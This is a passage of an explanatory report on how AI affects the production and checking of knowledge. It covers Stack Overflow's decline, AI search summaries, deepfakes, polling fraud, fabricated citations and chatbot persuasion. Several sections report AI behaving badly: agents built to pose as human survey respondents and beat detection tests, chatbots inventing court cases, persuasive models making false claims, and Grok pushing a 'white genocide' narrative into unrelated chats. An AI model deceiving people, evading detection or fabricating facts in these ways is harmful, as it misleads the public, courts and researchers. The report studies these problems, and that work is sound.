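For example, if *D* is 0.05 and *C* is 1, a precision of 4 stays constant, because 1/5 + 0.05 = 1/4. If AI halves *C* to 0.5, precision gradually falls to about 2.9, and the chance that the general estimate is close enough to be useful falls from 95% to 91%. This calculation holds effort at its new level, but in the full model effort falls again as knowledge shrinks, which lowers *C* further.

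How far the decline goes depends on the elasticity of effort, which is roughly the percentage by which people cut their effort when the reward for it falls by 1%. The critical value is 4. Suppose a community has very little general knowledge and makes just enough effort to maintain it, and then half of that knowledge is lost. Maintaining the rest takes a quarter as much effort, but the reward for effort also falls, to about 71% of its original level. With an elasticity of 2, people make half their original effort (0.71² = 0.5), which is more than enough, and knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 6, they make an eighth of their original effort, which is too little, and knowledge dwindles to nothing.

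When the elasticity is below 4, every community that starts with some general knowledge ends up at the same stable level. More accurate AI advice lowers that level but can't reduce it to zero. When the elasticity is above 4, a community may settle at a high level or collapse to zero, depending on how much knowledge it starts with. More accurate advice raises the minimum starting level a community needs to avoid collapse, and beyond a certain accuracy every community collapses.

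Moderately accurate AI advice can still leave people better off in the long run, but extremely accurate advice leaves them worse off. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore describe a policy of withholding AI advice until general knowledge has recovered, then capping the accuracy of the advice. The cap need not be low, since under their formula the best precision for a very large community with an elasticity above 4 is more than 80% of the level that causes collapse. Improving how people share what they learn helps at any level of AI accuracy.

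### The assumptions behind the result

Total collapse requires people to respond very strongly to incentives. At an elasticity of 4, a 10% cut in the reward for learning reduces effort by about a third. The paper is theoretical and doesn't estimate the actual elasticity, but it notes that professional requirements, such as a minimum number of years of medical training, make effort less elastic.

The basic model also assumes that AI supplies no general knowledge, although real chatbots explain diseases as readily as they comment on symptoms. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption in two ways. If AI also helps people pool what they know, their conclusions hold as long as this benefit doesn't grow too quickly as AI's advice becomes more accurate. If AI discovers general knowledge by itself, the stock of that knowledge can't fall to zero, but better personal advice still lowers it. AI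 already makes such discoveries in mathematics, where computers can check a proof. It seems less able to find out what a town council decided if nobody attended the meeting and wrote it down.

Finally, the equations keep the accuracy of AI advice fixed even as general knowledge disappears. A real language model that depended on human writing would probably give worse advice as that writing went out of date, and people would have more reason to find things out for themselves. This could stop the decline before general knowledge reached zero.

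### Peterson's simulation

Knowledge can also narrow while everybody keeps contributing. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) simulates 25 people who repeatedly choose between researching a subject in full, using a cheaper AI source, or doing nothing. The simulation represents the truth as a bell-shaped distribution, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones at the edges. Full research can find any of these ideas, but the AI source returns only those within 0.75 standard deviations of the middle, so it misses more than 40% of the distribution. The public's beliefs consist of the latest 100 findings from both kinds of source.

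People in the simulation earn more when they bring public belief closer to the truth, so they can notice that rare ideas have become valuable and return to full research. A language model cannot do this because it is trained on whatever its developers supply.

Peterson measures the gap between public belief and the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. After nine generations it was 0.09 when AI cost the same as full research and 0.22 when AI was 20% cheaper. The abstract describes the second gap as 2.3 times the first. With a 50% discount, the gap reached 0.40. (The paper calls this 3.2 times as far from the truth, but 0.40 is about 4.4 times 0.09.)

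These figures depend heavily on how much the AI source leaves out. When it covered everything within two standard deviations, the discount made little difference. The public lost some rare ideas even without generational turnover, but the loss kept growing only when each new generation mistook the narrowed range for everything there is to know. The simulation is best read as a warning about cheap sources with large gaps. Parikh's survey of one-word answers suggests that models favor common ideas when a question is open-ended, but a chatbot can also discuss an obscure idea if asked.

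### The fall of Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow is the clearest real case. The German technology site KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives these counts from the site's public database:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

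Stack Overflow's decline began long before ChatGPT. Many programmers blame the site's habit of closing questions quickly and its harsh tone toward beginners. But between the peak and ChatGPT's release, monthly questions fell by only about 7% a year. At that rate, the site would still have received about 82,000 questions in September 2026. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of programmers in the site's surveys who used AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025.

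A smaller sister site, for developers who work with the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, shows why the causes are hard to separate. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) reports that questions on the site fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, while the typical wait for a first answer rose from about 3 hours to 13. But the share of accepted answers that came from the site's most experienced members had already fallen from 53.5% in 2020 to 10.9% in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

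A drop in questions matters less if the answers already existed. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) had an AI model grade the difficulty of 54,600 Stack Overflow questions about the programming language Python. Over the three years after ChatGPT's release, basic questions fell from about a third of the total to 7%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. Basic questions declined mainly in subjects on which the site already had plenty of material.

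Han and colleagues conclude that complex knowledge persists while easy knowledge erodes, which is true of the shares of questions but probably not of the total numbers. If the same percentages applied to the whole site, advanced questions would have fallen from about 16,000 a month to about 2,200. Experts may be leaving too. *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (The News International, 2026) describes a University of Auckland study of 24,304 contributors, in which those with the highest reputations withdrew at an accelerating rate.

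Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes the company's reply that its critics "confuse a change in how people access knowledge with the disappearance of the knowledge". In the company's 2026 survey, 64% of developers said they visited less often for simple questions, but developers also reported asking harder ones and using the site to check AI answers. The old answers remain available and AI models still learn from them, but those answers can't cover software released next year. KIberblick considers it an open question whether models can learn about new software from manuals and published code instead.

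The company is also testing a service where AI agents post solutions for one another. If it works, AI answers could leave a public record, and the problem would come more from how companies design their products than from people's use of AI.

### People still ask on Reddit

Other communities have not declined as Stack Overflow did. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 Reddit communities that give advice on subjects such as law and computer trouble with 90 hobby communities, where a chatbot is a poorer substitute. Relative to the hobby communities, posts in the advice communities rose by an estimated 5.1% between the six months after ChatGPT's release and the same months a year earlier, and the data ruled out a relative fall of more than 3.4%. AI-written posts became only slightly more common in the advice communities, not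 enough to hide a large fall in human-written posts.

Ibrahim and Zaki also repeated the comparison at 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT could not have had an effect. They found changes as large as those other researchers had attributed to ChatGPT, because different kinds of community were already growing at different rates. This is a good reason to distrust early estimates of ChatGPT's effect on Stack Overflow, which put the fall at 14% to 25%, but a much weaker objection to attributing a 99% fall over nearly four years to ChatGPT.

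Reddit and Stack Overflow may differ because a programmer can run a chatbot's code and see whether it works. Someone with a difficult landlord can't test advice so easily, and may also want to hear from people who have been through the same thing. But the main Reddit comparison ends in May 2023, when chatbots were much weaker and fewer people used them.

### Visits to Wikipedia

AI can also reduce visits to pages that people have already written. In May 2024, Google began showing all US users AI Overviews, which are summaries above its search results. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared human visits from search engines to about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with visits to the same articles in German and French. Readers of the German and French versions mostly lived in countries without the feature. By the end of 2024, the English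 articles had lost 5.45% of their search visits relative to the German ones and 4.82% relative to the French. The researchers estimated the loss at about 100 million visits a month.

Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If American readers accounted for the whole decline, their search visits fell by roughly 12% to 14%. Google expanded the feature to other countries during the study, so the decline among Americans may have been smaller.

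If fewer people read articles, fewer could eventually edit them, since people can't correct an article they never open. Evidence for this is still thin. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite earlier work in which articles resembling ChatGPT's output lost more readers than other articles after ChatGPT's release. That work found weaker evidence that people also edited those articles less.

### Clicks to publishers, and Google's reply

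Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran the strongest test of how AI Overviews affect other websites. They recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google on a desktop computer and followed their browsing for two weeks in early 2026. For a randomly chosen group, a browser extension removed the AI Overviews and moved the other results up.

Overviews appeared in 42% of searches. In those searches, people who saw them clicked on ordinary results 0.38 times on average, compared with 0.61 times for people whose overviews were hidden, a reduction of 38%. Searches that ended without a click were 33% more common. A June revision changed the reduction in clicks to 39.8% and the increase in searches without a click to 34.5%, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. If people click as often in other searches as they do when overviews are hidden, the first version's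 figures imply about 16% fewer clicks on ordinary results overall.

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) also reports that, in browsing records from 2025, people clicked on a result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. These records can't show that the overviews caused the difference, because overviews may appear more often for simple questions that need no further reading.

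Google argues that overviews make searching easier and lead people to search more, and that their links send visitors to helpful pages. It has also said that the remaining visits are of higher quality. Agarwal and Sen found little support for these claims. People who saw overviews did not search more and were no more satisfied with their results. In an article about the experiment, Agarwal and Sen add that people who clicked through did not stay longer on the sites they reached, and that links inside the overviews produced only about 8% of all clicks. The experiment lasted only two weeks, however, so it can't rule out a slower increase in searching as people form new habits.

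Google's argument fits Reddit better. Ibrahim and Zaki cite research finding that Google's AI overviews increased comments in Reddit communities by 12%, with no detectable change in the number of posts. The overviews often cite Reddit, so a site can gain from them if it receives enough of the links.

Some news publishers have lost much of their search traffic. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Business Insider's visits from search fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025 and that the company cut 21% of its staff. AI Overviews can't explain the whole fall, since most people did not see them for the first two of those three years.

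A publisher can also offer AI answers itself. The Washington Post tested this in its site search in 2024 with 37,561 readers, some of whom saw an AI answer that cited up to five of the newspaper's articles. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) reports that the AI answers spread readers' attention more widely and increased how much shared information they read. Any clicks on the citations went to the newspaper that had paid for the reporting.

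### Do people learn less with AI?

Even if every website survived, people who rely on AI to think for them might learn too little to add anything new. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a study in which people who wrote essays with ChatGPT were worse at remembering their own arguments, though this doesn't prove a lasting loss of ability.

They also cite research in which AI helped customer service agents by giving them background information on the problem they were handling. But the agents could have done better work with AI without learning anything. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, people make better decisions with AI at first even as they put less effort into learning.

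A better test is to teach similar groups of students with and without AI, then examine everyone later without it. The result probably depends on how students use the AI. A student who asks for an explanation and then solves the next problem alone is likely to learn more than one who copies the answer.

### Will AI companies pay for new facts?

AI companies have a reason to prevent collapse, because a chatbot is less useful if it lacks information about this year's software or last night's council meeting. Some already pay for material. Google signed a licensing deal with Reddit in February 2024, and OpenAI partnered with Stack Overflow the same year.

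The Stack Overflow deal shows the limits of such payments. The company that runs the site signed it, but volunteers write the questions and answers. After the deal, monthly questions fell from 17,915 in December 2024 to 969 in September 2026. Licensing may help the company survive, but it gives programmers no new reason to post solutions. A newspaper can more easily turn the money into new knowledge, because it can hire reporters.

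Much of the money may go to large sites. Agarwal and Sen expect big publishers to negotiate deals while small ones lack the bargaining power, but this is their opinion, and they have no data on payments. They add that a fee can replace lost advertising more easily than lost subscribers, since a publisher can't turn people who never visit into subscribers. A publisher that relies on such fees also depends on the company that pays them. Agarwal and Sen suggest that this may be why Reddit has hesitated to renew its deal with Google.

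Publishers would have more bargaining power if they could credibly refuse to supply AI companies. Google now lets websites opt out of AI Overviews without losing their place in the ordinary results, but few seem to have done so. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (2026) checked whether sites disappeared from the overviews' citations after the option arrived. Sites that had already blocked Google from using their pages for AI were the most likely to leave, but among those that ranked on one page of results, the share with no citation was 62% to 64% before the change and 62% after it. Even Penske Media and Chegg, two publishers that sued Google, appeared in the overviews as often as before.

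A publisher that withdraws from Google's AI summaries alone gains little, because Google can still write the summaries from other sites' pages and show them above the search results. If most good publishers withdrew together, the summaries would probably get worse and Google would have more reason to pay publishers. But each publisher would then be tempted to return and get the citations that the others had given up.

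## Can people and institutions still check what is true?

A reporter's discovery is of little use if readers can't tell it from a fabrication, and AI has made fabrications easy to produce. Institutions can still check claims fairly well when they choose their own sources or can consult a reliable record. Checking works worst where strangers can submit as much as they like, as in many online surveys.

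### What a video is worth as evidence

Suppose a video appears to show a mayor accepting an envelope of cash in a restaurant. How far it should change a viewer's mind depends on its likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = chance of seeing the video if the event happened ÷ chance of seeing it if the event did not happen.

The viewer multiplies their earlier odds that the mayor took a bribe by the chance of such footage appearing if the mayor took it, divided by the chance of it appearing if the mayor didn't. Suppose the first chance is 0.8, because the restaurant has cameras. When a convincing fake took a studio weeks to make, the chance of footage appearing without a bribe might have been 0.01, which gives a ratio of 80. If any of the mayor's opponents can make a fake in an hour, that chance might be 0.2, and the ratio falls to 4.

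A viewer who thought there was a 10% chance of a bribe (odds of 1 to 9) would be 90% sure of it after watching the video in the first case and only 31% sure in the second, even if the video was genuine both times.

These chances are invented, and the real ones vary with the video's subject and source. Far more people would want to fake a video of a president than of a parish councillor. A newspaper whose own photographer filmed the mayor has much better evidence than one that found the clip on social media.

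Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, warns that societies may rationally come to discount digital evidence altogether. By the formula, ignoring a video completely is rational only when its ratio is 1, which here means that a fake is as likely to turn up as a real recording. A video with a ratio of 4 is still useful, and the ratios of independent videos multiply. Three such videos have a combined ratio of 64, nearly as good as one video used to be. But one forger can make three clips from three angles, so investigators have more reason to ask who filmed each one and how the file reached them. Provenance records, which show a file's origin and edits, are meant to help with that.

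### Calling real evidence fake

The belief that fakes are common is enough to help a person dismiss genuine evidence as fabricated. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend. The tactic doesn't require AI. In 2017 Jim Fouts, an American mayor, called recordings of himself insulting women and Black people "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed that they were genuine.

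*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether it helps politicians to falsely claim that a real scandal is fake, using five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults. Participants learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive or embarrassing. Most then saw either no response from the politician or a false claim that the story was fake. One version of the claim stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and the other tried to rally the politician's supporters by blaming political opponents.

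Two of the experiments presented the scandals both as text and as video. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much each claim raised support for the politician compared with no response.

| Claim | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can tell what is true | 0.19 | 0.24 | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Opponents are behind it | 0.15 | 0.21 | No significant effect | 0.14 |

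These effects are moderate. In the 2021 experiment, about 44% of people who read about a scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a response calling the story fake.

Calling a scandal fake failed in three of four tests when the evidence was video. The tactic also did not generally reduce trust in the media or consistently make people doubt the scandal. Some people may therefore have rewarded the politician for fighting back. Calling a story fake worked better than apologizing and at least as well as a plain denial, so politicians may get part of the liar's dividend from any denial. Schiff and colleagues also found that fact-checking could eliminate the dividend.

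The video results are the most reassuring, but they are also the most dated because they come from a time when few people had seen a convincing AI video. The tactic worked against video only once, in the 2022 experiment. By then, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes (realistic fabricated recordings) had fallen to 8%, from 22% in the 2021 experiment. But the 2022 experiment also took place just after the midterm elections, when party feeling may have been stronger. If the tactic fails against video because people think video is hard to fake, it has probably become more effective since.

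Some propagandists make this kind of doubt their goal. *Misinformation as strategy* (Ecker, Spearing and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing use of false information to make people uncertain and distrustful, as well as to persuade them of particular claims.

### What fact-checkers see

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, suspected that AI was involved in four of the fact checks it published in November 2024 and at least 27 in October 2025. Its *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025) calls this comparison anecdotal. Its *What's the harm?* (2026) says false AI-generated content makes up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks. Fact-checkers pick claims that are spreading and that they can test, so this share is a better measure of their workload than of what an ordinary person sees.

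In a study published in October 2026, Full Fact and the University of Westminster examined 112 pieces of AI-made or AI-altered misinformation that circulated in the UK between January 2025 and March 2026. The pieces included videos, audio, images and false statements by chatbots, and people had seen them tens of millions of times. According to Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, 94 left a substantially false impression and the other 18 were wrong only in a narrow sense. The analysts judged that 46 could cause or contribute to specific harms, such as street violence, financial loss or bad health decisions, and that the other 66 had little or no potential to do so.

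The 112 items are selected examples, so nobody can use them to estimate what share of AI misinformation is harmful. The analysts scored each item's potential for harm using a model of how false information leads to harm, but did not measure how many people it hurt. A comparison with 112 falsehoods made without AI would help to show whether the AI ones are worse.

Checking whether content is AI-generated would also miss a lot of what misleads people. Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026) reports an earlier Full Fact warning that misleading use of genuine information is more common than outright fabrication. For example, a test for AI-generated images would not catch a real photograph of a riot presented with the wrong date.

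### Opinion polls

Politicians and newspapers rely on polls to learn what millions of people think about issues such as a tax. How much AI endangers a poll depends on how the pollster finds people. Anyone can sign up for an opt-in survey, often in return for a small payment. For a probability survey, the pollster picks people at random, for example from a list of home addresses, and nobody else can join.

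Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent to test whether it could pass as a human respondent. The agent answered as simulated people, each with an age, education, income and home state, and kept its answers consistent with those details. Survey companies use attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer, to catch careless people and simple bots. The agent made 10 mistakes in 6,000 attempts at these checks. It also usually declined tasks that would have shown it could do things few people can.

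Westwood then calculated that between 10 and 52 fake answers per poll would have put the other candidate ahead in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. In a poll of 1,600 people, for example, a one-point lead is 16 people, so 17 fake answers for the trailing candidate reverse it. But a poll of that size has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so a one-point lead is not good evidence of who is winning. An attacker would have needed 55 to 97 fake answers to give the other candidate a lead larger than the margin of error.

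The calculation assumes that the fake respondents have already got into the poll. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that Westwood never tested this. They distinguish between a person who gets help from a chatbot, an agent that completes a survey when someone gives it the link, and an agent that stays undetected in a survey company's panel for months. Westwood demonstrated the second, but the threat to polling depends mostly on the third, since panels track their members' devices and past behavior. The critics also complain that Westwood withheld the agent's code. One of them works for Prolific, a large survey platform, and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply.

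Pollsters who recruit at random are better protected against fake respondents, partly because cheating on their surveys earns much less. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on the future of polling, Courtney Kennedy estimates that five fake accounts, each completing 200 opt-in surveys a day at $1 each, would earn $30,000 a month. Members of Pew's panel, whom Pew first contacts by post, take fewer than two surveys a month at about $11 each, so using a chatbot would earn them at most $22 a month. Westwood also thinks that surveys recruited from address lists are probably immune.

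### How many survey respondents are AI?

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, October 2026) is the best measurement so far of AI agents answering online surveys. The researchers gave 12 detection tests to AI agents and to 211 people who took the survey in person. Some tests were useless because more than 16% of the real people failed them. The researchers kept the five tests that caught many agents and that fewer than 2% of people failed, and flagged anyone who failed at least one.

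By this standard, 2.4% of the people tested in person looked like AI. On the seven online platforms, the share ranged from 6% at Prolific to 41% at Amazon's Mechanical Turk, with the other five between 8.6% and 19.6%. Prolific's share was not significantly higher than the in-person group's. Some of those flagged were probably people who pasted in text or looked up answers.

Mechanical Turk respondents rated using AI to complete surveys much more ethical than the in-person group did, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers removed the flagged responses.

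A study funded by Prolific found far less AI in survey responses. It flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* The study used only participants with high approval ratings, which may partly explain why it found less. Most of the flagged responses probably came from older scripted bots, because their quality was poor, while chatbots that took the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure. Westwood pointed out that nobody outside Prolific can verify the results, because the company hasn't released its detection tool.

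The cost of faking answers protects surveys for now. An expert who knew all of Zhang and colleagues' tests built an agent that the tests never detected, but it cost $6.23 to run for each completed survey, which paid $1. That loss would deter someone cheating for the money but might not deter someone who wants to mislead voters, since 97 fake answers would cost about $600. That person would still have to get the fake accounts into the sample.

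People do most of the cheating in online opt-in polls themselves. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) analyzed an opt-in survey of 11,114 Americans from November 2024. Ten percent said they had visited the International Space Station, and 18% gave an impossible answer to at least one of four such trap questions. Only about 1% of written answers were probably written by AI, although subtler AI answers may have gone unnoticed.

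Mercer also found that a check can make a survey worse. One method kept only respondents whom the researchers could match to a list of registered voters. The share who had said yes to at least ten of 15 yes-or-no questions, a typical sign of someone clicking through for the money, rose from 7% before the check to 12% after it. Many honest people had refused to give their names and addresses, and some cheats had supplied details that matched.

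*The Fraud Problem Reshaping Survey Research* (Dutwin, 2026) repeats an industry estimate that 40% of interviews outside probability surveys in 2025 were probably fraudulent, with people committing most of the fraud. The estimate comes from a webinar, and Dutwin runs a probability panel that competes with those surveys. Still, the rates in Mercer's survey leave little doubt that opt-in polling had a serious problem before capable AI agents arrived.

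### Scientific papers

Reviewers of scientific papers have long treated sophisticated prose as a weak sign of careful work, much as officials did with well-argued letters from the public. In *Science* in December 2025, Kusumegi and colleagues reported on about two million preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before journal review. After researchers appeared to start writing with AI, they posted about a third more papers on a server used mainly by physicists and computer scientists, and over 50% more on servers for biology and social science.

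Among papers without signs of AI use, those with more complex writing were more likely to be published later in a journal. The opposite was true of AI-assisted papers, so complex writing in that group was slight evidence of weaker research.

The researchers identified AI use from the text, so they will have misclassified some papers. People may also start using AI when they have more results to write up. The increase was especially large for researchers in Asia, many of whom are not native English speakers, so some of the extra papers may be sound work that its authors would once have struggled to publish.

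In January 2026 the company GPTZero reported about 100 invented references in roughly 50 of the 4,841 papers it examined from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Several reviewers had approved each paper, though references should be easier to check than prose, since a cited paper either exists or doesn't. The organizers replied that a wrong reference doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper's findings. That is true, but it suggests that nobody looked the reference up.

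Some reviewers also have AI write their reviews. Pangram, another company that sells AI detection, classified 21% of about 75,800 reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference as entirely AI-generated. Such reviews may contain fewer factual errors than human ones, as the small *Sem-Detect* comparison found. But an editor who asks for three reviews wants three separate judgments, and gets closer to two if two of the reviewers paste the paper into the same chatbot.

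### Invented citations in court

Lawyers cite earlier rulings to support their arguments, and the other side has a strong reason to check them. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers for a plaintiff suing an airline cited six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The airline's lawyers could not find them. In June 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 fine on the plaintiff's lawyers and their firm, and ordered them to write to the real judges whose names appeared on the invented opinions.

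The publicity did not stop others. By November 2025, a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 cases around the world in which courts had dealt with AI-fabricated material. Many involved people without a lawyer. The database can include only fabrications that somebody caught, so it doesn't show how many went unnoticed.

Judges have responded with harsher penalties. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama concluded that fines were not deterring lawyers. She removed three lawyers from a case, reprimanded them publicly and referred the matter to the state bar, which can take away their right to practice.

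Invented cases have also appeared in courts' own decisions. In a Georgia divorce case, a trial judge signed an order, drafted by the husband's lawyer, that relied on nonexistent cases. An appeals court threw the order out in 2025 and fined the lawyer $2,500. The error came to light because the wife appealed, and someone who couldn't afford to appeal would have remained bound by the order.

Looking up a lawyer's citation in a legal database takes a few minutes, but if the ruling is real, checking whether it decided what the lawyer claims takes longer because somebody has to read it.

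### When submissions outgrow the checkers

A journal, a court and a fact-checking charity all have a limited number of people who can check things. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers a month and can review 1,000. Submissions then rise by 30 a month, while the journal finds enough new reviewers for only 10 more. The gap is 20 papers in the first month, 40 in the second, and so on, so after *n* months the backlog is

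20 × (1 + 2 + … + *n*) = 10*n*(*n* + 1).

| Month | New papers | Papers the journal can review | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1,360 | 1,120 | 1,560 |
| 24 | 1,720 | 1,240 | 6,000 |
| 36 | 2,080 | 1,360 | 13,320 |

The backlog after two years is nearly four times the backlog after one. By month 36, reviewers would need almost ten months to clear it even if nobody submitted another paper.

Most editors would reject more papers unread or ask reviewers to work faster before letting the queue grow that long. To keep up with submissions in month 36, reviewers would have to spend about a third less time on each paper. Outsiders would then see more published mistakes but no backlog. In *Epistemic Destabilization*, Singh (2025) calls this wearing down of overloaded checkers "validation fatigue" and proposes ways to measure it, but provides no new data.

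### Does AI make checking cheaper too?

If software halved the work of reviewing a paper from month 24 onward, the journal could review about 2,500 papers a month instead of 1,240. It would clear its backlog in about nine months even if submissions kept rising. This depends on whether AI can do the checking well enough.

Language models can find mistakes that people have missed. In *To Err Is Human*, Federico Bianchi and colleagues used GPT-5 to search published AI papers for objective errors, such as faulty formulas and miscalculated figures. Experts examined 316 of the suspected errors and confirmed 263, or 83%. Reviewers had missed all of these, though most were minor. The other 17% were false alarms, so someone still had to check the list.

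Sina Semnani and colleagues at Stanford built a similar tool to find contradictions in Wikipedia. They estimated that at least 3.3% of the facts in the English edition conflict with another fact in it. In a trial, experienced editors using the tool found about 65% more contradictions in the same time. People were hardly doing this work before, because no volunteer could hold millions of articles in mind.

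Chatbots do worse at judging whether a picture or video is real. Hello Rayo's *False information spread following Southport stabbings made by AI for profit* reports that Grok said a genuine police video of a protest was fake and a fabricated image of the Bondi Beach shooting was real. In August 2026 Full Fact published examples of several chatbots giving false information about wars and AI-generated images. OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used developer interfaces instead of the ordinary apps, and Google added that the models were out of date.

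The successful tools had the easier task of comparing one text with another, and a person confirmed the result. When someone asks a chatbot about a clip on social media, the chatbot may have only a link and a few excited posts to work from, and the person will often take its answer as final.

Checkers also face opponents who adapt to their tests. Zhang and colleagues caught every fully automated agent except the one whose designer knew their tests, which they never caught. They therefore advise researchers to keep changing the tests. The same risk gives a company like Prolific a good reason to keep its detection tool secret, but as long as it does, outsiders have to rely on the company's own claims about how well the tool works.

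## Do AI persuasion and fabricated content change public opinion?

In paid experiments, a single conversation with a chatbot can move political opinions by ten points or more on a 100-point scale. Most of that effect fades within months, and few people have such conversations in ordinary life. There is no good evidence so far that AI has changed the result of a national election, though small effects are hard to detect in elections.

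### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*) reports three experiments with almost 77,000 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. Those who talked to the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved 11.8 points further toward the position it argued for than people who had no persuasive conversation.

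Conversations persuaded people more than written arguments did. A 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved people's opinions 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 3.6 points more than the message did. Facts were also more persuasive than psychological techniques. Models told to offer plenty of facts and evidence moved opinions 10.6 points. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved them 8.3 points, and models told to appeal to a person's moral values moved them less than that.

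The researchers also trained a scoring model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of freely available models. A Llama model small enough to run on a laptop became about as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o, so a propagandist would not need access to a leading company's best system.

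Personal information increased models' persuasiveness much less than many people had feared. Giving models details such as a person's age, party and existing opinions added 0.4 points to an average effect of 8.5 points.

### Why accuracy fell as persuasion rose

About 81% of the models' claims were accurate overall, but the most persuasive setups did worse. When GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. The setups estimated to be most persuasive made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7%, or between six and seven, were inaccurate. The average setup made 5.6 claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

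The false claims don't seem to have persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, a model pressed for many claims runs out of well-supported ones and moves on to weaker ones. The scoring model couldn't prevent this because it was trained to predict changes of opinion, not whether a claim was true.

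### Champions and canvassers

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a later study by several of the same researchers, compared AI with skilled people. These included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how much each kind of persuader changed people's views in a text conversation, compared with a chat about something non-political.

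| Persuader | Change in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | About 10 |
| AI without limits | About 13 to 14 |

Forty-three of the debaters practiced against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place, but this coaching did not significantly improve their results. Slowing the AI down narrowed the gap far more. Without limits, it wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the AI had to write at a human pace, its checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

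Participants were bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relationship to whether participants felt the persuader had lied.

In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with either an AI or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. The AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. However, the canvassers had to type, and they may be less persuasive in a chat window than in the face-to-face conversations they have for a living.

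### The same ability can correct errors

Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in 2024 that talking with a chatbot reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites a later review of nine trials that found an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations, a large effect for beliefs that many people assume argument can't change.

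Costello and his colleagues also found that the chatbot did not reduce belief in real conspiracies, such as MK-Ultra, a secret CIA program. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, take this as a sign that AI may persuade better when the evidence supports its claims. The result is encouraging, but a model that has learned that MK-Ultra was real may also argue against it less forcefully. In the experiments with debaters, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and other research has found that AI can lead people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. A chatbot's ability to correct errors therefore depends on what its operator wants it to argue.

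### Eight weeks of quiet argument

Velez and his colleagues wanted to know what would happen if a company secretly told its chatbot to promote a political view. In May 2025, Grok began mentioning a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball. People noticed quickly, but they might miss a subtler attempt.

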